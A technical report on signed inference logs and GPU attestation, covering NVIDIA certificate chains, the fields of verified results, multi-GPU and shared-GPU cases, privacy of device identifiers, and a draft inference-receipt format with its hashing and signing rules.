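# Hardware-signed audit logs for GPU inference: what attestation can and cannot show

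## What a signed inference log is meant to prove

A signed inference log records the requests an AI model has answered. Every entry carries a digital signature made with a key that a reader can trace to particular hardware. Inference means running a finished model to get an answer, as opposed to training it. The operator, who runs the servers, keeps the log. Someone else reads it, often much later and without access to the machines, and has to decide how much of it to believe.

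### From request to response

A customer's program sends a request, usually text, to the operator's API (application programming interface). A load balancer picks one of many servers to handle it. On that server, an ordinary processor (CPU) runs the serving software, which adds the operator's standing instructions, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them as numbers to one or more graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and do most of the arithmetic. They compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the more likely tokens at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is finished.

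Large services are more complicated than this. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), the company runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, including NVIDIA GPUs, and splits each model across tens of chips or more because it is too big for one. The customer sees only the returned text and perhaps a token count for billing.

### Who wants proof

The customer has the most obvious reason to want a signed log. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what an operator could do without the customer seeing: use a smaller model when the servers are busy, store weights at lower precision than advertised, skip layers, shorten the context, do less reasoning than the customer paid for, or return a stored answer to a similar earlier question. All of these save the operator money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out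 that an operator may also reroute requests simply because the right model is overloaded, rather than out of greed.

The text of a response reveals little about which model produced it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from the output of the same models at reduced precision, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.65%, about the same as guessing. Statistical audits over many responses do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that detects an operator who diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model, with a detection rate of at least 69% in 13 of the 16 substitution settings tested. But such an audit assesses a service over thousands of requests. It can't show a customer which model produced a particular answer, because partial substitution leaves no visible trace in any single response.

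Some sellers seem to misdescribe their models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its characteristic answers. The test is probabilistic, and the finding is little evidence about the official APIs. It matters to auditors and to readers of research because Zhang and colleagues also found 187 academic papers that had used shadow APIs, and results in those papers may come from models other than the ones named.

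A regulator is in a similar position, with higher stakes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes monitoring, which shows a regulator what happened, from verification, which confirms that the monitoring report is true. Operators already meter and log requests in great detail, but verification is less advanced. In documentation from May 2026, Ansari found no hardware-attested inference offered through the model APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon, although the underlying hardware was on the market.

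Operators can use such a log too. The Anthropic postmortem describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers configured for a much longer context, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations did not detect the problem users were reporting. An ordinary unsigned log would be enough for internal debugging, but the signature matters when the operator has to convince somebody else. The log also has to record more than the model's name, which would have looked correct here even though the requests went to a server with the wrong configuration.

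### Digests, signatures and isolated machines

A digest is the short, fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns input of any size into 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. An operator can therefore put the digest of a long conversation in a log and keep the conversation private. Anyone who has the conversation can recompute the digest and compare it with the one in the log.

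Anyone can compute a digest, however, so a person who alters a record can also replace its digest. A digital signature addresses this because producing a valid one requires a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes, and a signature made for one message is not valid for any other.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a format for signed records of single inferences. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The draft warns that the signature proves only that the serving software asserted a claim, not that the claim is true. Song objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

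The reader of a signature also needs to know whose key made it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on, forming a certificate chain that ends at a root key the reader has to accept in advance. For a processor, the root key normally belongs to the manufacturer.

A nonce is a fresh random value that a checker sends along with a question. An answer that contains the nonce must have been produced after the question was sent, so nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. The checker has to choose the value because, as Tsyrulnikov notes, a nonce that the answering machine picks gives no protection against such reuse.

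Software with full administrative control of a computer can normally read and change anything in its memory, including private keys. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its owner's software. A virtual machine is a complete operating system that shares a physical computer with others. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a whole virtual machine protected by a CPU's TEE. Intel and AMD make server CPUs that support CVMs, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU that could extend the protection to its own memory.

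A measurement is a digest of firmware, software or configuration, recorded by the hardware. Measurement proceeds in layers. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's reference architecture for attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a device whose read-only memory contains the first code to run. That code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. A bootloader that has been tampered with cannot erase its own digest if the layer below has already recorded it where the bootloader cannot change it.

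### Attestation, once through

Attestation is a hardware-signed statement about a device's identity and the software or firmware loaded on it, which another party then checks.

The checker begins by sending the machine a nonce. The hardware collects its measurements, adds the nonce and signs both with an attestation key, a private key inside the device. The result is called an attestation report, or usually a quote for CPUs. The checker follows the certificate chain from the attestation key up to the manufacturer's root key and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares each measurement with a reference value, the measurement expected from an approved version of that component. If they match, the machine loaded the approved versions. Someone still has to decide what to do with that result, such as whether to send the machine confidential data or accept records that it signs.

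Birkholz and colleagues give the parties names that the field now uses. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against certificates and reference values. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, and for an inference log this is the customer, auditor or regulator. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably.

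One company can hold several of these roles. NVIDIA makes and endorses the GPUs, publishes their reference values, runs a service that reports whether their certificates are still valid, and offers another service that acts as verifier. Using all four is convenient, but it means the relying party trusts NVIDIA at every step.

A successful attestation describes a machine at one moment, often at start-up, and doesn't cover individual customer requests. Ordinary logs record every request, but they are often unsigned and their formats vary between operators. The inference receipt proposed in Tsyrulnikov's draft is meant to combine the two. It is a signed record that commits to one request, its response, the model and the attested environment.

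### Request 1042

Suppose an auditor holds a log entry according to which model M answered request 1042 on GPU G at 14:03. The signature checks out. The entry reads as a single fact, but the auditor who relies on it is accepting five claims:

1. The entry is unaltered since signing.
2. Known software in an isolated environment signed it.
3. GPU G is genuine and served that environment.
4. Model M computed this response from this request.
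5. The log omits nothing.

The five need different evidence. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing API traffic, makes the same point by comparing existing techniques that cannot replace one another. Signatures on web messages establish which parts of a message the sender signed, tests of a model's output suggest which model a service runs, and attestation identifies the code and environment.

The easiest claim to check is that nobody has altered the entry since it was signed. The auditor needs the entry, the signature and the public key. However, whoever controls the private key can still write a different entry for request 1042 and sign that one instead.

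To accept that known software signed the entry, the auditor needs an attestation report from the CVM and reference values for software that someone has examined. The auditor also needs a link between the CVM and the receipt key, which the serving software uses to sign its records. Without that link, an operator could present a genuine report from a well-configured machine alongside an entry signed somewhere else.

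The CPU's report does not cover the GPU, so GPU G has to produce its own. The auditor also needs some reason to think that GPU G was working for that CVM when the request came in, and was not just a genuine device elsewhere in the building. Tsyrulnikov's draft leaves this out. A receipt from a server with an H100 covers only the CPU side, and the draft forbids presenting it as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. An auditor could therefore have good evidence about the software but none about GPU G.

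The fourth claim is the one most customers care about. This report calls it inference integrity, meaning that the stated model, with the stated settings, produced the recorded response from the recorded request. It is broader than what Zhang and colleagues call model provenance integrity, which concerns only whether the service runs the advertised model. Inference integrity also fails if the right model runs with the wrong settings, or if someone tampers with the computation partway through. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) addresses such tampering by an adversary who controls privileged software on the server and alters intermediate results.

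A log entry may contain digests of the request and the response, which fix the exact bytes of each. As Tsyrulnikov states, they do not prove that the response is the model's output for that request. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find a similar limit in the credentials that data centres issue to running software, which authenticate "the container and not the content".

An auditor can check inference integrity indirectly, by establishing which software ran and then arguing from its code that it must have used model M, or directly, by checking the computation itself. Song takes the direct approach, with a mathematical proof that the operator holds a record of the computation consistent with the promised model, up to a stated tolerance. The proof doesn't show which GPU did the work. An auditor might therefore have strong evidence about model M and none about GPU G, which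 is a good reason to treat the two claims separately.

Entry 1042 cannot show whether other entries are missing from the log. If the operator answered another request on a second server that keeps no log, entry 1042 would look exactly the same. A transparency log, an append-only log whose keeper can be caught altering or removing entries, protects what the operator has submitted but cannot reveal what the operator held back. The recorded time of 14:03 could also be wrong, because the signing software read it from a clock, and the signature preserves that reading whether or not it was correct.

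### Whom the auditor suspects

Evidence that is good enough against one kind of cheat can be worthless against another. Five adversaries matter for a log like this:

- An outside intruder breaks in over the network, or intercepts records on their way to the auditor, and tries to forge, change or misdirect them.
- Another tenant rents a virtual machine on the same physical computer and tries to read or disturb its neighbour's memory.
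- The cloud host's software, above all the hypervisor that creates and schedules virtual machines, can read and change everything in an ordinary virtual machine, and CVMs exist to stop it.
- An operator with physical access can open the server and attack the chips and wiring directly.
- The chip vendor controls the root keys and the firmware, so a dishonest or compromised vendor could make a false device pass as genuine.

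Trusted execution environments are best suited to cloud hosting, where a customer brings software they trust and wants protection from the computer's owner. With an inference log, however, the party under suspicion is often the operator, who chose the serving software and may own the machines it runs on. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device allows several attacks, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same model elsewhere. Even when the hardware is not compromised, attestation still requires trust, which according to Song shifts to the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like).

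Ansari's survey grades attested inference against twelve kinds of adversary, combining four roles (developer, deployer, user, or someone who modifies the model) with three levels of capability. It rates attested inference as adequate in two cases, partial in six, inadequate in one and not applicable in three. The exact counts deserve little weight because they are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater checked only a sample of the survey's readiness ratings. It is easier to accept the survey's general finding that none of the twenty mechanisms it covers, including attestation, is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

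## How a GPU proves its identity, and what its report covers

Entry 1042 names GPU G as the device that did the work. The name's reliability depends on its source. Anyone can copy most GPU identifiers from one log to another, but one kind of identity depends on a secret key inside the chip.

### Identifiers that software supplies

Administrators usually inspect NVIDIA GPUs with the command-line tool nvidia-smi. NVIDIA says the tool accepts four identifiers for a GPU: an index, the serial number of the circuit board, a UUID (universally unique identifier) and a PCI bus ID. The index is the GPU's position in the driver's list, counting from 0. The bus ID shows where the GPU connects to the server, so in practice it works as a slot number. The UUID belongs to the individual GPU.

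NVIDIA warns that the index order can change when a server reboots and that several GPUs on one board may share a serial number. It recommends the UUID or the bus ID for consistency. This advice suits an administrator who trusts the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. It is less useful to an auditor who suspects the operator, because all four values reach the log through the driver and then through the program that writes the entry. Either program could substitute another value, and the signature on entry 1042 would still be valid.

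A GPU with a hardware-backed identity proves it by signing a fresh challenge with a private key. Knowing the GPU's name doesn't help anyone else produce that signature.

### From the fused key to the signed report

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of how its GPUs perform attestation. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned one of a server's eight H100s to a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and intercepted calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools to extract the GPU's certificates and attestation reports. They used patents to fill some of the gaps.

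In the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host system. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the key, identifying the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

The GPU signs attestation reports with the private half of a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with its Device Identity Key. When the GPU starts, unchangeable code on the chip runs first, and the GPU then loads and authenticates its firmware. It derives the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key's public half.

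The attestation key depends on both the chip and its firmware, so a GPU that starts with different measured firmware derives a different key and can't sign with the approved version's key. The verifier also checks whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the attestation report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a verified result, includes a field for this check.

Outsiders can't observe these steps directly. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA attributed attestation to one security processor inside the GPU in a talk and to a different one in its patents. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right, but an auditor still has to rely on NVIDIA's account of how the most sensitive part of the chain works.

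The verifier, which in this setup runs inside the CVM, collects five certificates:

1. The Attestation Certificate contains the public attestation key.
2. The Device Identity Certificate identifies the chip and vouches for the Attestation Certificate.
3. The Provisioner Certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device certificates.
4. The Model Certificate connects the provisioner to the root.
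5. The Root Certificate is self-signed and is where the chain ends.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the rest. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier discards the one it receives and uses its own copy. It checks the signatures up to that root. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, because signatures made with a stolen key would otherwise still be accepted.

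The verifier requests the attestation report only after that. The report consists mainly of 64 measurement records, each with a type, a size and a digest of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA measures only selected items that matter for security, because measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical.

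The verifier uses the driver and VBIOS version numbers to download a reference integrity manifest for each from NVIDIA. Each manifest is a signed file of reference values with its own certificate chain. If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails verification.

The GPU supplies the version numbers, so a match means that its measurements agree with the manifest for the version it reports. An old version with a known security hole could still match its own manifest, unless NVIDIA has revoked it. The auditor should therefore set a minimum version and check the version numbers as well as whether the measurements match.

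It is also somewhat unclear whether a GPU must pass attestation before it can run programs. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that it must. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) explains that the driver waits for a "ready" setting, which users can also switch on by hand. Answering requests in confidential mode therefore doesn't prove that a GPU was attested, so the operator has to keep the verifier's result as evidence.

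### Reading the verified result

NVIDIA returns the result as a set of signed tokens, one for the overall outcome and one for each device. In the current version of the format, a GPU's token has 31 fields. Many of them record intermediate steps, such as whether the verifier downloaded a manifest. The following fields matter most to someone reading an inference log.

| Field | What it supports | What it leaves open |
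|---|---|---|
| Device identity (`ueid`) | One particular physical GPU produced the report | Where the GPU was and what it was running |
| Hardware model (`hwmodel`) | The GPU is of the stated type | Whether a given request used it |
| Nonce and nonce match | The GPU made the report after someone chose the nonce | Whether the auditor can trust whoever chose it |
| Certificate status | NVIDIA still vouched for the device when the verifier asked | Whether NVIDIA revoked the certificate later |
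| Secure boot (`secboot`) | The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed | Whether that firmware is current or free of faults |
| Debug status (`dbgstat`) | Debugging facilities were on or off | Whether someone changed the mode after a later reset |
| Measurement match (`measres`) | Measured firmware and configuration agree with the manifests | Everything that NVIDIA doesn't measure, including the serving software |

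The device identity is the field to compare with the name in entry 1042. The standard these tokens follow defines it as a permanent identifier for one manufactured device. Version 1.0 of the result includes the driver-reported UUID, but versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit it. An operator whose log contains only UUIDs may therefore need a separate table linking them to device identities to match its entries to newer attestation results, and the auditor would have to trust that table.

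Debug status matters because NVIDIA's GPUs have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA says a GPU in this mode fails attestation. But its ready setting is already on, so it will accept work if the operator skips the check.

A pass can also depend on an option the operator chose. NVIDIA places a temporary hold on the manifest certificates of pre-release drivers. Its remote verifier used to pass these drivers by default, but since December 2024 it has done so only on request, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the verifier's version history. The result includes a warning field for such cases, but an auditor who reads only the overall outcome would miss it.

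"Driver" is probably the most misleading word in the result. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver itself. A developer in the thread had assumed that the measurements were digests of the driver that runs in the operating system, but the GPU still passed attestation after the developer compiled and loaded a modified version of that driver.

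This is one developer's test, but the explanation fits how the chain works, since a GPU can measure what runs on it but not what is in the CPU's memory. This limit also makes driver-reported identifiers even less reliable, because a modified driver could report a false UUID to the logging program while the GPU still passes attestation.

Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU side. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* advises customers to do two separate checks: turn on Secure Boot in the virtual machine, so that only signed GPU drivers load, and then attest the GPU. The section on signing keys explains how an auditor can join CPU and GPU evidence.

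### Nothing about the model or the request

None of the 31 fields identifies a process, container, model, request or response. In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a developer asked on NVIDIA's forum whether the report could also cover the workload on the GPU at a given time. Going by the list of fields, it can't. The "runtime measurements" in the list are the measurements in the attestation report, not a record of the workload. They are called "runtime" only to distinguish them from the reference values in the manifests.

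NVIDIA measures the GPU's firmware and configuration, which are the same for every customer, so it can publish reference values for them. The report omits a model's weights and the programs that process them because the serving software loads these later, and NVIDIA has no reference values for an operator's private model.

Attestation also typically happens only once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA, so GPU G usually signs its report before request 1042 exists. The report would be the same if the operator then loaded a smaller model than M or left the GPU idle all afternoon.

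The newest format for attestation results is still version 3.0, which NVIDIA's remote verifier has offered since April 2025. It split some combined checks into separate fields but added none for the workload. NVIDIA released several versions of its attestation library between January and March 2026, but the library's documented fields are still those of version 3.0.

NVIDIA's 2026 reference design for running AI software in confidential containers includes a check on the workload, but not through the GPU. A container packages software with the files it needs, and it starts from a stored copy called an image. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists the image's digest and signature separately from the GPU's reference values. So an operator can prove more about the serving software than the GPU report covers, but an auditor shouldn't accept the GPU report as a substitute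 for that separate proof.

### A model split over eight GPUs

So far, entry 1042 has named a single GPU. This is often wrong for a large model, because several GPUs each hold part of the model and work together on every token.

On H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA supports this with a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs, and the four switch chips that carry data between them, to one CVM. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs. The entry should then record eight device identities. Labels such as "gpu-3" in the verifier's result can't replace them, because the number only reflects the order of the submitted evidence.

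An operator with fewer genuine GPUs than claimed might submit evidence from one of them several times. Prem, a company that sells access to models running in CVMs, says its verification software guards against this by rejecting duplicate GPU identities. It says the software also requires the set of GPUs to match NVIDIA's signed overall result, and the whole set passes or fails together.

Eight different genuine GPUs could still be in eight different servers. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes identifiers for the physical links from each switch to its GPUs, and the GPU results can list the same links from the other end. A verifier can compare the two lists to check that the eight GPUs are wired together. These fields are optional, so the auditor should find out whether the operator's verifier asked for them.

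This still shows only that all eight GPUs were available to the same virtual machine, not that all eight worked on request 1042. Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) also send data to each other unencrypted. Gu and colleagues note that an attacker who can intercept this traffic may be able to read or alter it. Altering it could corrupt an answer without changing any measurement in the eight reports.

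Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt these links. NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 are inconsistent about whether customers could use this yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one CVM as a current mode, while that month's release notes limit a CVM to one. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the container design listed both single-GPU and multi-GPU support for the Blackwell B200.

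Eight is also too few for some services. Anthropic, as described earlier, splits each model across tens of chips or more. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists a June talk by NVIDIA on attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system in its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. A log entry for such a rack would probably need to refer to a stored list of devices, since repeating dozens of identities for every request would be wasteful.

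A service may also run many copies of the same model behind its load balancer. Prem's software attests the service for one model, receives a session ID and attaches it to the customer's request. It reuses a successful session for 30 seconds. Prem says this doesn't prove every detail of scheduling or load balancing behind the service. An auditor who wants to know which group of GPUs handled request 1042 needs the serving software on that group to record it.

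### One GPU shared by several tenants

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one GPU into as many as seven isolated parts. If customers in different virtual machines used different parts of GPU G, all their log entries would show the same device identity, and the verified result has no field that identifies a part of a GPU.

It is unclear whether this can happen with confidential computing switched on. An NVIDIA product page advertises MIG on Hopper and Blackwell with confidential computing isolating each part. But in the forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user reported that the system would not enable MIG in confidential mode, and a reply said that NVIDIA didn't currently support the combination. In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user noticed that NVIDIA's first white paper showed several tenants on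 one GPU and that the later one didn't. Someone who had not tried it suggested that it might work.

The deployment documents are better evidence than the product page because they list the configurations that NVIDIA has validated. The 2026 documents list only configurations that assign whole GPUs to a CVM. Nertney and Mandakolathur also state that virtual machines don't share GPUs assigned this way. For now, an auditor can reasonably treat an attested GPU as belonging to one CVM at a time, and should ask for an explanation if an operator claims otherwise.

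That rules out sharing between virtual machines but not between customers. An inference server normally batches many people's requests inside a single virtual machine. GPU G could be working on request 1042 and dozens of others at once, and its identity would be the same for all of them. Only the serving software tracks which response belongs to which request.

### A GPU replaced overnight

Suppose GPU G fails and a technician puts another H100 in the same slot. The new GPU may well have the same index and bus ID, so a log that identifies GPUs by either would not show the replacement. The device identity does change, because the new chip has its own fused key.

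Firmware updates cause the opposite problem. If the operator updates firmware used to derive the attestation key, GPU G will sign its next report with a new key even though the hardware is the same. An auditor who tracks devices by attestation key would think the GPU was gone. The Device Identity Certificate is a better way to track the GPU, because it belongs to the chip and stays the same after the update.

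An operator might also swap the GPU deliberately, attesting a genuine H100 at start-up and then trying to send the work to something else. The adversary that Gu and colleagues describe can detach and reattach GPUs, move them to other CVMs or remove them from the server. The encrypted session between the CPU and the GPU makes a swap harder because the GPU loses its session keys when it resets. A later section covers how strong that link is.

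The operator can limit the damage by linking each log entry to a particular attestation result and repeating attestation after every restart, reset or change of hardware. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA recommends regular attestation but doesn't give an interval. With daily checks, the auditor would rely entirely on the encrypted session and the serving software for up to a day at a time. For entry 1042, the auditor would want a successful attestation of GPU G before 14:03 and another afterwards, with no reset in between.

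A certificate's status can also change over time. NVIDIA might revoke GPU G's certificate in June, after the GPU answered request 1042 in March. The operator should keep the revocation status from March, and the auditor should also check the current one. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate because a key leaked, the March result may deserve less trust too, because whoever had the key could have forged a report, and the date of a leak is often uncertain.

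### The privacy cost of a permanent identifier

A GPU's identity doesn't change, though the GPU may work for many customers and several owners over its life. This makes the identity useful for auditing, but also for tracking. If an operator put raw device identities into receipts, customers who compared them could work out that they had used the same GPU. A competitor who collected enough receipts could estimate how many GPUs the operator has and when it adds more. The identity doesn't reveal a GPU's location, but anyone who learns the location once can attach it to every other record from that device.

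NVIDIA already sees some of this information. According to the privacy notice for its remote verifier, NVIDIA collects IP addresses, each GPU's unique identity and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. It uses this data to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting, and deletes it when it no longer needs it for those purposes.

Running the verifier locally only reduces the disclosure to NVIDIA. The local verifier that Gu and colleagues examined still checks with NVIDIA whether each certificate is valid, and one certificate is unique to the chip. NVIDIA can therefore learn that someone is checking that chip, and roughly from where. It would not learn the contents of any prompt, since the GPU report contains none.

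A plain digest of the device identity would be little help in a public receipt, because it would be just as permanent and people could link records by it instead. The operator could combine the identity with a fresh random value before computing the digest, and reveal both to an authorised auditor. Customers would then see unrelated values, while the auditor could still confirm that GPU G was used for entry 1042. But customers could no longer check the hardware without the auditor's help.

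Keeping prompts out of attestation records is easier. Prem advises customers to record the hardware identity, the verifier's version and the outcome, but not prompts or responses. These records are still sensitive in bulk, and operators may have to keep them for years. They can't rely on NVIDIA to keep copies, because it promises to delete its own data.

### Other accelerators

Most public information about GPU attestation concerns NVIDIA, and even independent verifiers tend to build on its formats. Intel's verification service, for example, accepts evidence from up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request and follows NVIDIA's token format. Using Intel's service may reduce reliance on NVIDIA as verifier, but NVIDIA still makes the chips and holds the root key.

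The evidence for other hardware is thin. Gu and colleagues mention research on confidential computing for Graphcore's IPUs, a type of AI processor, and for neural processing units, but note that such hardware can generally be modified more freely than a commercial GPU. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios rack as an open-standards alternative to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, but that description doesn't establish whether each AMD GPU signs a report with comparable fields.

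If an operator uses several kinds of chip but can attest only its NVIDIA servers, the log will have strong hardware evidence for some requests and none for the rest. Entries from the other chips could still carry valid signatures from the serving software, so the log should state which entries are supported by accelerator attestation.

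## What goes into the digest of one inference

A signed record that contains a digest of the request commits the signer to particular content, because the digest matches only that request. The operator's number for the request, such as 1042, helps people find the entry, but nothing ties it to the words the customer sent or received, so the operator could attach it to a different exchange.

Each record also needs a unique ID to distinguish inferences whose digests match. If two customers send exactly the same request, the request digests are identical, and if the answers are only one word long, the response digests may be identical too.

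The Attested Inference Receipt in Tsyrulnikov's draft combines an ID with several digests. The draft's July 2026 revision has enough detail to build a receipt for request 1042 field by field.

### A receipt for request 1042

The receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones. The serving software fills them in once the model has finished answering.

One field holds a random 16-byte receipt ID. The receipt has no field for the operator's own number, and nobody can add one, because verifiers must reject a receipt with any unknown field. The operator therefore needs a separate table linking 1042 to the receipt ID. The customer also needs the receipt ID. At Phala, a company that sells inference from TEEs, the customer uses it to fetch the receipt, according to the company's *verify signature* documentation.

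Two more fields hold SHA-256 digests of the request and the response. Others hold the model's name and version, which are free text chosen by the operator, and a digest that identifies the model's files. An optional field records how the operator computed that digest. The operator can hash a single weights file, join several files in order of filename and hash the result, or hash a manifest that lists a digest for each file.

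The manifest is the best choice for model M because it can include the tokenizer and configuration files. A digest of the weights alone would not have shown the wrong context setting in the Anthropic incident.

The format has no field for settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The request digest covers the temperature if the customer sets it in the request, but a server default may go unrecorded. Tsyrulnikov lists temperature, random seed and stop sequences as candidates for a later version. A verifier could then reject unexpected values but generally couldn't confirm that the software had used the recorded ones, because production accelerators don't give identical results on every run.

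The receipt also contains a digest of the CPU's attestation report, typically made at start-up, and a copy of the measurements in that report. The other required fields are the issuer, the time the inference finished, a format identifier, a policy version, a sequence number, the duration, the peak memory use and a security mode. A typical receipt is smaller than a kilobyte.

### From fields to signed bytes

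The software has to turn these fields into a string of bytes before it can sign them. If two programs wrote the same fields in different orders, they would get different bytes, and a genuine receipt could fail verification.

Tsyrulnikov's format avoids this with CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a compact binary format similar to JSON, the text format most APIs use. Each field has a number, such as 6 for the finishing time, and the fields must appear in a fixed order without duplicates, so the same fields always produce the same bytes.

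It is more dangerous when different records produce the same bytes. Suppose a simple logger joins the request and the response, then hashes the result:

| | Request | Response | Joined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | `Dose in mg:` | `150` | `Dose in mg:150` |
| Record B | `Dose in mg:1` | `50` | `Dose in mg:150` |

The two records have the same digest because SHA-256 received identical input for both, even though one answer is three times the other. An operator who signed record A could later present record B with the same valid signature.

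Putting each field's length in front of it solves the problem. Record A becomes `11:Dose in mg:3:150` and record B becomes `12:Dose in mg:12:50`, so the digests differ. NIST's *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a US government standard, defines a hash function, TupleHash, that encodes every field unambiguously for this reason.

Outsiders can exploit the flaw too. The *TupleHash128* documentation for the programming library PyCryptodome describes a bank that authorises a deposit of 100 for user "joe" by hashing the joined text `deposit100joe`. Someone who registers as "000joe" and deposits 100 gets a valid credential for depositing 100,000 to joe.

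According to Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature*, the company's EigenAI inference service signs a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, "concatenated together with no separators". The prompt is itself the joined text of every message in the request, so the signature doesn't show where one message ends and the next begins. If someone moved a boundary, a customer who kept the original request would notice, but an auditor who saw only the operator's version would not. The documentation therefore goes too far in describing a valid signature as proof that the prompt and output are authentic.

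Tsyrulnikov's format hashes the request and response separately and stores each digest in its own numbered field, so text can't move from one to the other. The draft also allows model files to be joined before hashing, but it mentions no lengths or separators, so bytes could move from the end of one file to the start of the next without changing the digest. Files altered this way might well fail to load, so the practical risk is probably small, and the manifest avoids it.

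A domain label is a fixed piece of text, added before hashing or signing, that identifies the purpose of the data. In NIST's example, someone uses the label "key fingerprint" when hashing a public key and "email signature" when hashing an email. An attacker then can't pass off a digest made for one purpose as one made for the other. In Tsyrulnikov's format, the data to be signed begin with the label "Signature1", and the receipt key may sign only receipts.

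The software signs this label together with a short header and the encoded fields. It uses Ed25519, a widely used algorithm that produces a 64-byte signature. The format allows no other algorithm, so an attacker can't make a verifier accept a weaker one. The verifier must check the signature before it reads the fields.

### Which fields a reader can check

The signature covers every field equally, but a signed claim can still be false. Tsyrulnikov therefore sorts the fields into three classes:

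- *Self-asserted* fields have only the serving software's word behind them.
- *Externally corroborable* fields can be compared with something the reader already holds.
- *Attestation-corroborable* fields can be compared with the CPU's attestation report, once a verifier has validated it.

| Field in the receipt for request 1042 | Class | What the reader can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt ID | Self-asserted | Nothing |
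| Issuer | Self-asserted | A list of accepted issuers |
| Finishing time | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| Format identifier | Self-asserted | The fixed value in the draft |
| Model name; model version | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| Policy version | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| Sequence number; duration; peak memory | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| Security mode | Self-asserted | Nothing |
| Method for the model digest (optional) | Self-asserted | The list of allowed methods |
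| Request digest | Externally corroborable | The original request |
| Response digest | Externally corroborable | The original response |
| Model digest | Externally corroborable | A known digest of model M's files |
| Nonce (optional) | Externally corroborable | The value the checker sent |
| Digest of the CPU attestation report | Attestation-corroborable | The report itself |
| CPU measurements | Attestation-corroborable | The validated report |

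Eleven of the 16 required fields are self-asserted, including the model's name and the time, which an auditor would probably read first in entry 1042.

The security mode is self-asserted and can mislead readers. In Tsyrulnikov's March 2026 version, one example value was "FullAttestation", which a reader could easily mistake for a verifier's finding. The July version allows only "production" and "evaluation". A dishonest program can still write "production", so a verifier should give that value no weight and use the field only to reject receipts marked "evaluation".

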